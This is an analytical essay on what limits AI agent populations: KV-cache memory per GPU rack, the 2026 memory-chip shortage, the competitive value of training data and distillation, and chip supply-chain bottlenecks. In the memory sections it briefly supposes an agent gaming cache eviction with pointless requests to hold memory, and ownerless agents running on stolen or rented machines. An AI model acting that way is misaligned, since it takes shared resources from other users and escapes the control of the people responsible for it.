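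An agent's stored notes are ordinary files, and 128,000 tokens of English text take up about half a megabyte. The cache for the same text in Llama-3-70B is about 80,000 times larger. An agent with years of notes may need no more HBM than one with none, as long as it reads only a few pages at a time. But to use a note, it must load the text into its context and build the cache for it, which takes computation.

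Prices give a rough idea of what it is worth to keep a cache instead of rebuilding it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, charges $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they are still cached (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Each time an agent returns to a 128,000-token context, having it cached therefore saves the user about 35 cents, or about $35 over a task with a hundred such steps.

### One rack, worked through

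Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many copies of Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, can usefully share a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each copy reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. The rack has 13.4 TB of HBM with a bandwidth of 576 TB per second, according to Nvidia.

The model's trillion weights take up 500 GB at half a byte each. Reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds, so reading them for each of the 1,000 tokens takes 868 milliseconds. While a copy is generating text, its context averages 8,500 tokens and its cache takes up about 265 MiB, or 278 MB. Reading that cache 1,000 times adds about 0.5 milliseconds per copy. The arithmetic takes 1 millisecond per copy for the input and 0.3 milliseconds for the output.

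The rack can read memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the pace. With 100 copies, the rack needs 918 milliseconds for reading and 130 for arithmetic. Doubling the copies to 200 raises the reading time to 968 milliseconds, so the rack produces nearly twice as much text in almost the same time. This continues until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at just under 1,100 copies with the rounded figures here and at 869 in Epoch's more detailed calculation. Beyond that point, adding a copy slows the others down without increasing the total output.

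With 25,000 tokens of input, the efficient batch size is only 130 copies per rack, because the computation needed to process the input grows faster than the input's length. At the end of 2025 the world had about 1.9 million GB200 chips, enough for 26,400 racks. At Epoch's efficient batch sizes, those racks would run about 23 million copies with the shorter contexts or 3.4 million with the longer ones.

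These figures come from an idealised model and give the number of copies at which a rack's output stops rising. More copies could run, but each would be slower. With 869 copies on a rack, each would write more than 700 tokens a second, about 20 times the 35 that Epoch assumes users expect. After comparing its model with 111 real test runs, Epoch cut its estimate of a rack's output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second each, about 11,400 copies could share that output, which would be 300 million copies across all the GB200 racks.

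In Epoch's example, the rack also processes the whole input from scratch for every request, which agents rarely need. *DualPath* (2026) found that agents typically reuse more than 95 per cent of their context from one step to the next. Without most of the input arithmetic, memory becomes the main limit, and its capacity and bandwidth each set a separate ceiling on the number of copies.

The weights take up about 0.5 TB of the 13.4 TB of memory, which leaves 12.9 TB for caches. A 128,000-token cache takes 4.2 GB, so about 3,100 fit.

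The bandwidth limit depends on the required speed. At 35 tokens a second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds per token, and Epoch's calibration subtracts 5 of those for delays. In that calibration, real systems reached only about 30 per cent of their specified bandwidth. At that rate, the rack can read about 4.1 TB in the remaining 23.6 milliseconds. The weights account for 0.5 TB, which leaves 3.6 TB, enough for about 850 caches of 4.2 GB each.

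| Context (tokens) | Cache per copy | Copies per rack where output stops rising (Epoch AI) | Copies per rack at 35 tokens a second, limited by bandwidth | Copies per rack that fit in HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 869 | 12,900 | 46,400 |
| 25,000 | 0.83 GB | 130 | 4,300 | 15,500 |
| 128,000 | 4.2 GB | – | 850 | 3,100 |

Across all the GB200 racks, memory bandwidth limits the number of copies to about 340 million at a context length of 8,000 tokens and 22 million at 128,000. Memory capacity limits it to 1.2 billion and 81 million at the same lengths. An estimate of how many AI agents the world's chips can run therefore means little without a context length and a writing speed.

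Speculative decoding raises the bandwidth ceiling. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each reading of the memory can produce more than one token. Epoch estimates that this makes writing about three times faster. At that speed, the rack could just read its entire memory in the time allowed, so capacity would be the tighter of the two memory limits.

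Epoch estimates that the world's arithmetic capacity for running models grows 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Epoch's measures of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have grown about tenfold a year. Epoch warns that these measures may exaggerate the growth in demand for large models because they also count small ones.

### Running copies and waiting agents

An agent spends much of its time waiting for a web page to load or a program to finish, while its cache sits idle. In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when many such agents share one H100. They used a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which left 32 GiB of the chip's memory for caches. A 50,000-token context took 4.6 GiB, so only about six could fit at once.

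With 20 agents running, the caches took up 127 GiB. The chip served only four to nine agents at once, however many the researchers started. Under heavy load, up to half of the agents were waiting for their caches to come back from slower memory.

That slower memory is either the server's ordinary memory (DRAM) or a solid-state drive (SSD). Fetching a 5 GiB cache from an SSD takes 1 to 2.5 seconds. The researchers' system predicts when an agent's web search or program will finish and moves the cache from the SSD to DRAM just before it does. This cut the share of requests held up by the SSD from 45–76 per cent to under 10 per cent.

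Waiting agents can therefore use cheaper memory, while agents that are writing need HBM. A GB200 rack also has 17 TB of ordinary memory, with about a fortieth of the HBM's bandwidth. That memory could hold the caches of another 4,000 agents with 128,000-token contexts, but it would be far too slow to run them.

When agents share one owner's machine, the rule for clearing the fast memory decides which of them has to wait. The usual rule removes the data that has gone unused longest, so agents waiting for a slow program are more likely to lose their cache. An agent that knew the rule could keep its cache in place by sending a pointless request every few seconds, which would leave less memory for the others. A system called Continuum reserves the space while an agent waits, but other agents then have to queue for idle memory.

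Estimates of the whole AI population also depend on whether they include AIs that are waiting or only those that are running. In its intermediate scenarios, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that between 60,000 and 400 million digital minds could be active at the same time by 2030, if they get 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the world's compute. Many more could exist if most of them were active only occasionally.

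Memory can also be used to check Chan and colleagues' estimate, based on tokens alone, that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. If each researcher had a 128,000-token context on a model like Kimi K2.6, their caches would take 84 million GB. At about 80 GB per H100 equivalent, OpenAI's fleet had roughly 140 million GB of HBM at the end of 2025, and about half the fleet was serving customers. The caches would need slightly more memory than that half had. But each researcher would write fewer than six tokens a second on average, so many of the caches could be in slower memory at any given time.

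### How much compression helps

Better software can greatly reduce the memory a model needs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of Chinese open models whose caches, at a million tokens, are about 2 per cent the size of those in a common design. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reported a cache of 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what the previous Flash model used. The new model saves space by letting several layers share one cache and storing most of it in 4-bit numbers.

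Kimi K2.6's cache needs about 33,000 bytes per token, 37 times as much as DeepSeek's. If it were as small as DeepSeek's, a GB200 rack would have room for about 113,000 contexts of 128,000 tokens instead of 3,100. To run them all at 35 tokens a second each, the rack would have to generate about 4 million tokens a second, ten times what Epoch expects from it. Something other than memory capacity would therefore probably limit the number of contexts to well below 113,000.

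Some methods relieve both memory limits, and others relieve only one. Storing numbers with fewer bits saves both space and reading time. Deleting old parts of the cache does too, but the model may later need what was deleted. Sparse attention, in which the model reads only the most relevant parts of its cache for each token, saves reading time, but *Lachesis* (2026) points out that the cache takes up as much room as before. In the table above, sparse attention could raise the bandwidth ceiling of 850 copies but not the capacity ceiling of 3,100.

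Developers can also use up the savings by building larger models. Kimi K3, which followed K2.6 in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Only 24 of its 93 layers have a cache that grows with the context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calculates that K3's cache takes up about 24 GiB at a million tokens, while the cache of a same-sized model without this design would take up 2.5 TiB.

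But K3's weights take up around 1.4 TB, almost three times as much as K2.6's. If K3 stores its cache in 16-bit numbers, as that calculation assumes, a GB200 rack has room for about 3,500 copies at 128,000 tokens each, only slightly more than the 3,100 for K2.6. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers would roughly double K3's number.

Contexts are getting longer too. *Lachesis* found that the longest context in an agent's work was 29 times that of an ordinary chatbot conversation. If developers cut the cache per token to a quarter and agents then use contexts four times as long, the memory holds the same number of copies as before.

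### One lineage or many on the same machine

Copies of the same model can share its weights, and if they all start from the same instructions, they can also share the part of the cache that covers those instructions. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a context of 25,000 tokens, and the first 20,000 are the same for every agent. If each agent's cache is stored separately, the caches cover 25 million tokens in total. If the shared part is stored once, they cover about 5 million, so the caches need about a fifth of the memory.

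Different models cannot share weights or caches in this way. Suppose a GB200 rack runs ten unrelated models of Kimi K2.6's size, with 87 copies of each. The weights take up 5 TB instead of 0.5 TB. To generate one token for every copy, the rack must read ten sets of weights instead of one. Reading memory for 1,000 tokens per copy takes about 9.1 seconds instead of 1.3, so the same number of copies runs at about a seventh of the speed.

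This gives a large lineage an advantage regardless of how capable its model is. A small group of agents with its own model needs much more hardware for each token than an equally small group using a popular model, unless it can fill its machines. An ownerless agent on a stolen or rented machine would be especially disadvantaged, because the machine would have to hold and read all the weights to run only a few copies.

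### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

HBM is made from stacks of DRAM chips, so it competes for factory space with the ordinary memory in phones, PCs and servers. *AI가 바꾼 공식* (Park, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes a TechInsights analyst who says HBM uses larger chips and needs extra stacking and testing. HBM therefore takes far more silicon wafers than the same amount of ordinary memory.

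Suppose a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If each wafer of ordinary memory yields one unit, a factory that switches 30 of its 100 wafers to HBM makes 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 of HBM. Its total output falls from 100 units to 80, even though it processes as many wafers as before.

In the third quarter of 2026, the world's DRAM makers earned nearly $200 billion, 369 per cent more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026), which cites the research firm Counterpoint. They shipped only about 4 per cent more memory, so buyers paid about four and a half times as much for the same amount of memory. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the boom, and the newest HBM was approaching $4.

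At $1.90, the ordinary memory needed to hold one agent's 128,000-token cache for Kimi K2.6 costs about $64. At 25 cents, it would have cost about $8. Memory for a cache as small as DeepSeek's costs less than $2 even at the higher price, so developers now have a strong reason to compress their models' caches.

HBM revenue nearly doubled in that quarter, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint attributes this to agents creating demand for general-purpose servers, which use ordinary DRAM. Measuring the memory available to AI by HBM alone misses this demand.

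### Who got the memory

Buyers with money and early contracts did best. By October 2026, SK Hynix, one of the three largest memory makers, had sold more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*), so a newcomer could compete only for the rest.

But a contract didn't guarantee delivery. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory-module maker Team Group, said his company had contracts but couldn't get enough chips under them. It had to buy the rest on the open market, where prices were 30 to 50 per cent higher.

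Much of the shortage fell on companies outside AI. Phone and PC shipments dropped by about 20 per cent. Apple raised the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and reportedly cut its orders for parts. Samsung made a record profit as the largest seller of DRAM, but its phone division made an operating loss. In June, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026) reported that makers of cars, medical devices and telecoms equipment also faced higher prices.

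OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken his remarks out of context.

In this case, companies outbid other industries for a scarce input before they ran short themselves. AI developers cannot keep doing this indefinitely. Chen said that AI servers and business customers already take most of the world's DRAM. If AI servers alone took 60 per cent and total output grew by 4 per cent, they would get only 73 per cent more memory the next year even if they took all of it. The stock of AI compute has been roughly tripling each year. Once other industries have little memory left to give up, that growth can continue only if factories make much more memory or each chip needs less.

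Politics also affects who can buy from whom. China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, has about 30 per cent of the Chinese market and almost none of the North American one, according to Park. American companies short of ordinary DRAM now have to weigh their need for it against the longer-term risks of Chinese chips, as Williams (2026) discusses in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*.

The shortage would also raise the rent an ownerless agent pays for a server. Agents that share one owner's machines don't pay that rent, but the owner may respond to the shortage by cutting their quotas. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours to manage demand.

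Long contracts are more valuable when supply grows slowly. A buyer with contracts for 10 per cent of the world's DRAM output would still have 9.6 per cent a year later if output grew by 4 per cent, whereas a stockpile of AI chips shrinks much faster as a share of the world's total.

Suppliers expect the shortage to last for years. Chen thinks the worst will be over by mid-2027, but doesn't expect supply to meet demand before the second half of 2028. SK Hynix has said the shortage will last until 2030. Chen's company and SK Hynix both sell memory and benefit when customers hurry to sign contracts, so there is reason to treat their forecasts with some caution.

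Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and notes that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. In that case, a competitor that had signed a multi-year contract at fixed 2026 prices would pay more for memory than rivals that had waited.

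## Deciding what training data is worth to a competitor

Data is a non-rival good. The owner of a dataset can sell it to every developer in the world and still have it, while a memory maker can sell each chip only once. Holding a dataset gives an advantage only while others can't get it, and one leaked copy can end that advantage.

Training data matters to a competitor that wants a better successor or wants to reproduce by teaching a new model. A finished model doesn't need it to run, however many copies there are. The contest over data is therefore mostly between companies and states that train models. Agents sharing one owner's machines rarely choose what data the next model is trained on, and an agent without an owner would need a training cluster before a dataset was useful to it.

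### When public text runs out

A model gets most of its general knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Much of that text is public, and nobody can withhold it. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Website owners can block crawlers from new pages, but they can't recall existing copies. Public text also stays useful for a long time, since a model can still learn grammar and history from old pages. But somewhere between 2 and 16 per cent of pages disappear each year, so a developer that saved them early may have text that a newcomer can't find.

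*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the limit on training text. It estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95 per cent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 per cent of that text seemed good enough to train on, but the same text can be used several times, which brought the usable total to about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets of the time had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The paper's median date for reaching the limit is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

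In 2026 the shortage of training text seems to be worsening gradually rather than approaching a date when text runs out. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write that data has already replaced compute as the bottleneck, because developers discard most raw web text and repeat the best of it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematical and medical text, and text in languages other than English as especially scarce.

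Repeating text helps for a while. A common formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth is

$$\hat{D}=U\left(1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

where *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of extra passes over them and *R\** is a constant fitted to experiments. The first extra pass is worth almost as much as new text, and later ones add less and less. However many passes a developer makes, the total can't exceed *U*(1 + *R\**).

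Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found this formula too optimistic. After enough passes over the same text, a model starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, and larger models reach that point sooner.

Developers can also use extra compute to train a better model on the same text. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately, with a much stronger penalty on large weights than usual, and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the prediction that the saving holds for larger datasets is an extrapolation.

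### Ten times more data or ten times more compute

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The most widely used is the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in one of the original estimates and fitted the formula again:

$$L=\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}+\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}}+1.8172$$

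*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.8172 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too little data and too small a model. Training takes about 6*ND* operations.

Suppose a general developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, the combination used for the original Chinchilla model. The size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the loss is 1.974.

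If this developer gets ten times more text but no more chips, the formula predicts no benefit. Training on each token takes computation, so to use all 14 trillion tokens the developer would have to shrink the model to 7 billion weights, and the loss would rise to 2.031. Ignoring the extra text would give a lower loss. In practice the developer could benefit by training on only the best tenth of the text, but the formula leaves this out because it treats all tokens as equally good.

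With ten times more compute and no new text, the developer can train a model with 700 billion weights, and the loss falls to 1.929. If it also had as much new text as it wanted, the loss would fall to 1.921. It therefore gets 85 per cent of the possible gain without new text. With a hundred times more compute, it gets 74 per cent.

Suppose a specialist has the same chips but works in a field with only 14 billion tokens. Assume that repetition makes them worth five times as many, the most that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for. A 70-billion-weight model would then have a loss of 2.124. Ten times more data would lower this to 1.996, and the specialist already has enough compute for ten passes over the larger dataset. Ten times more compute would allow a model ten times larger, with a loss of 2.079 at best. The real loss would probably be higher, because large models overfit sooner on repeated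 text.

| Competitor | Loss at the start | With ten times more data | With ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General developer, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.974 | 1.974 | 1.929 |
| Specialist, 14 billion tokens | 2.124 | 1.996 | 2.079 or worse |

Before estimating what data is worth to a competitor, an analyst should therefore find out whether that competitor has compute it can't put to good use. As compute grows faster than text, general developers gradually move towards the specialist's position.

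The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern, because Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 data points from a published chart, and the models in it had at most about 16 billion weights. The formula also covers only pre-training, while developers now compete for several kinds of data that they use later in training.

### Data that a holder can keep to itself

The owner of a private archive can refuse to sell. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that the start-up General Intuition rejected a $500 million bid from OpenAI for its video game recordings. General Intuition uses the recordings to train its own agents and gets about 2 billion new clips a year. Many archives keep their value for decades. A sale is hard to undo because the buyer can return the files and still keep the model it trained on them.

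An owner that does sell must decide whether to sell to one buyer or to all of them. Suppose an archive is worth $40 million to a developer that has it alone, but $12 million to each of five rivals if they all have it. Selling to all five brings in $60 million, so the owner has no reason to offer exclusivity. An exclusive sale would make sense if sole possession were worth $100 million.

User interactions are records of what people asked an AI system to do, which answers they accepted and how they corrected the rest. Only the company that runs the service has them all. These records go out of date faster than books because the products and what people ask of them keep changing, so a steady supply of users is worth more than a collection of old records. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices and ByteDance's videos are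 at least as good as what Apple or Google has.

Other developers have to buy such records. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang and Wang, 2026), a report on China's AI data companies, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. At those prices, 10,000 records of user actions cost 10 to 30 million yuan. The report also mentions a leak of 4 TB of data from Mercor, an American data supplier. After such a leak, the owner still has all its data, but rivals may also have copies.

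Reinforcement learning environments are practice tasks with automatic grading, such as returning a pair of shoes on a copy of a shopping website. The model tries each task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to higher scores. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

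These tasks become less useful for training as models improve. If a model succeeds on all 64 attempts at a task, every attempt gets the same score, so there are no better attempts for training to reinforce. A stockpile of easy tasks therefore loses its value to a leading developer, although a weaker rival could still learn from it.

Developers can keep their own environments secret, but an outside supplier learns what its customers are working on. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that after Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers, several other developers mostly stopped using it so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most. Suppliers can also serve both sides of a rivalry. Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports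 Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

Laboratory and factory measurements are the easiest data to withhold, because outsiders can't repeat them without the equipment. A measurement of an alloy's melting point stays accurate indefinitely, but production-line readings lose much of their value when the factory changes its machines.

The outputs of AI models are harder to protect, because a developer that sells access to its model sells those outputs to anyone who pays. They also lose value quickly, since the next model can usually produce better ones.

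### The dispute over distillation

In its original technical sense, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. Companies rarely reveal those probabilities in full. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, the word now usually means collecting a stronger model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones.

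A model's answers cost little compared with the model itself. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At $15 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $1.5 million.

Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 of using fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as a memo from Fudan University (2026) recounts. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through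 resellers called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

Some details of the accusation don't fit together. The advisory says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The advisory also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3. These problems weaken the advisory's account of particular models more than its claim that large-scale collection took place.

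China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common practice and pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

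Distillation itself is legal, and Chinese researchers have described it openly in papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. At talks in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

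### How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further, but not ten times. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. If the factor is three, distillation would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to about 3.3-fold, which would be a large contribution but would still leave much to explain.

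The evidence for this guess is patchy. When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, the apparent saving was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science questions but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. An analyst who looked only at the mathematics result would conclude that distillation could close the whole gap.

Lambert thinks the effect of training on a stronger model's answers is shrinking. Developers use the answers mainly to give their own model its first reasoning habits. The model then needs a great deal of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that the answers give a model a very good start, but doubts that losing them would slow the Chinese laboratories much. Interconnected expects a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack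 the large technology companies' own data.

The official's claim is possible but unproven. Testing it would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which no outsider can do. Distillation also helps a follower much more than a would-be leader, since a model trained only to imitate another has little chance of overtaking it.

American developers can protect their models' outputs only by making their products worse or selling them to fewer people. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers those accounts receive, which would also harm any honest customer flagged by mistake. A developer can keep its strongest model private, but it gives up the income from selling access. Delaying rivals by even a few months may be worth the lost income in a close race, but in a long race the developer probably needs the money more.

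### Whether models can make their own data

If a model could produce all the data its successor needed, neither public text nor distillation would matter much. Models come closest to this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5 per cent of attempts. If it tries 64 times, it has a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution. The checker identifies that solution and the developer trains the next model on it, so the developer has used compute to obtain data that the old model could rarely produce in a single attempt.

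Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at one task, at 500,000 tokens each, cost $480 in compute. Using the task in five training runs brings that to $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay more for good tasks. It sells such tasks and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because a badly made task wastes all the compute spent on it.

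Bad tasks are common even in well-known collections. Huang and Wang report that OpenAI stopped using the programming test SWE-bench Verified after finding serious problems in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks it examined. A faulty checker can reject correct solutions or reward wrong ones, and the next model learns from those errors. With automatic checking, the scarce resources are therefore good problems and reliable graders rather than answers.

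A model that learns from its own unchecked outputs can get steadily worse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents. If the model writes 10,000 documents, each with the same chance of mentioning the fact, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them does, in which case a successor trained only on those documents will never see it. Over several generations, rare facts disappear. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites a 2024 article in Nature by Emily Wenger about such failures. Mixing in the original human text helps prevent the loss.

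Unchecked outputs can still be useful. Kim and colleagues found that training a new model using predictions from an equally large one lowered the loss, because the new model learned more from the same original text. But information theory implies that processing a dataset can't add information about the world that the dataset didn't contain. This limit matters little in mathematics, where the answers follow from the axioms and computation alone can find them.

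In other fields, somebody has to measure the answer. A model can suggest a million battery designs in an afternoon, but somebody has to test the batteries to find out how they age. If a test takes 1,000 charging cycles of three hours each, it lasts 125 days. A laboratory with 100 test stations gets about 290 results a year, and ten times more compute doesn't raise that number. A competitor that wants more results needs more test stations, or access to somebody else's.

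Simulation can replace some measurements, but Bryant and Liu (2026) note in *Practical Scaling Laws* that models of physical systems often learn from simulations that are expensive to run. They also note that medical imaging models need labels from experts. Their scaling law shows how to divide a budget between buying new examples and training longer on the old ones. As examples get more expensive, the best split shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes. A competitor with plenty of chips and no laboratory can use this approach for a while, but it cannot correct a simulation that is wrong about the real battery.

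## Measuring the capacity to make more hardware

A competitor that wants more hardware depends on a chain of companies in several countries to make it, and the slowest of them limits how much the competitor gets. For each stage of the chain, an analyst should find out who can do the work, how long new capacity takes to build and what it costs.

### From a design to a running rack

Designing an advanced chip takes thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Nvidia has more than 80 per cent of the market for AI graphics processors, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. A new generation of chips typically comes out every one or two years. Design is the easiest stage for a rich newcomer to enter, and AI systems could do much of the work, because most of it happens on computers.

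A fab then prints the design onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, using light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it. Nikon and Canon make other lithography machines but have never sold an EUV machine. ASML (2026) reported that it could make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and was looking into a similar increase for 2028, which would bring the total to 105 to 110 machines a year.

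By October, ASML's chief executive expected supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the AI chips produced with these machines. It said that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators in 2024 used its technology. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel already makes some of its processors in volume with ASML's newest type of EUV machine, which TSMC doesn't plan to use until 2030. TSMC's rivals therefore have the equipment, but they made hardly any AI accelerators in 2024.

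TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years. Adding a fab for an existing process is faster. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometre process, the second newest, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. Building in a new country adds time. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and took more than four years to reach volume production there.

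TSMC has a capital budget of $60 to $64 billion for 2026. It is spending 70 to 80 per cent of that on its advanced processes and 10 to 20 per cent, or roughly $6 to $13 billion, on packaging, testing and related work.

Packaging joins the processor to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC does much of this work itself, and Wei said in July that its packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing method, because each chip that another company packages lets TSMC sell another wafer. The memory is also in short supply, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

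The last stage, assembling racks and building data centres, is the least concentrated because many companies can do it. The slow part is getting electricity. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) quotes Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, as saying that some power transformers ordered for American sites won't arrive until 2029. This is one person's remark about one country, but it is consistent with the delays that local opposition and grid limits already cause for American data centres.

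### Finding the slowest stage

An analyst can compare the stages by converting each one's capacity into finished accelerators. Suppose a fab sets aside 10,000 wafers a month for a large AI chip. Each wafer holds 60 dies (individual pieces of silicon), 40 of them work, and each accelerator uses two. The fab can then supply dies for 2.4 million accelerators a year. Suppose also that each accelerator needs eight stacks of memory and 2.7 kilowatts of power, about what a GB200 draws including cooling.

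| Stage | Capacity | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 a month | 2.4 million |
| Packaging | 2 million packages a year | 2.0 million |
| Memory | 14.4 million stacks a year | 1.8 million |
| Powered buildings | 4 gigawatts of new supply a year | 1.5 million |

Available power would limit the number of accelerators entering service to 1.5 million a year, so doubling the supply of wafers would not raise that number. One more gigawatt would raise it to 1.8 million, at which point memory would become the limit.

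In late 2026, the tightest stage worldwide seems to be making the chip itself. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who say TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter and still couldn't meet demand. Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC expects the shortage to worsen in 2027. TSMC reached this view after checking its customers' finances and sending a team to the United States to look at power supplies and building sites.

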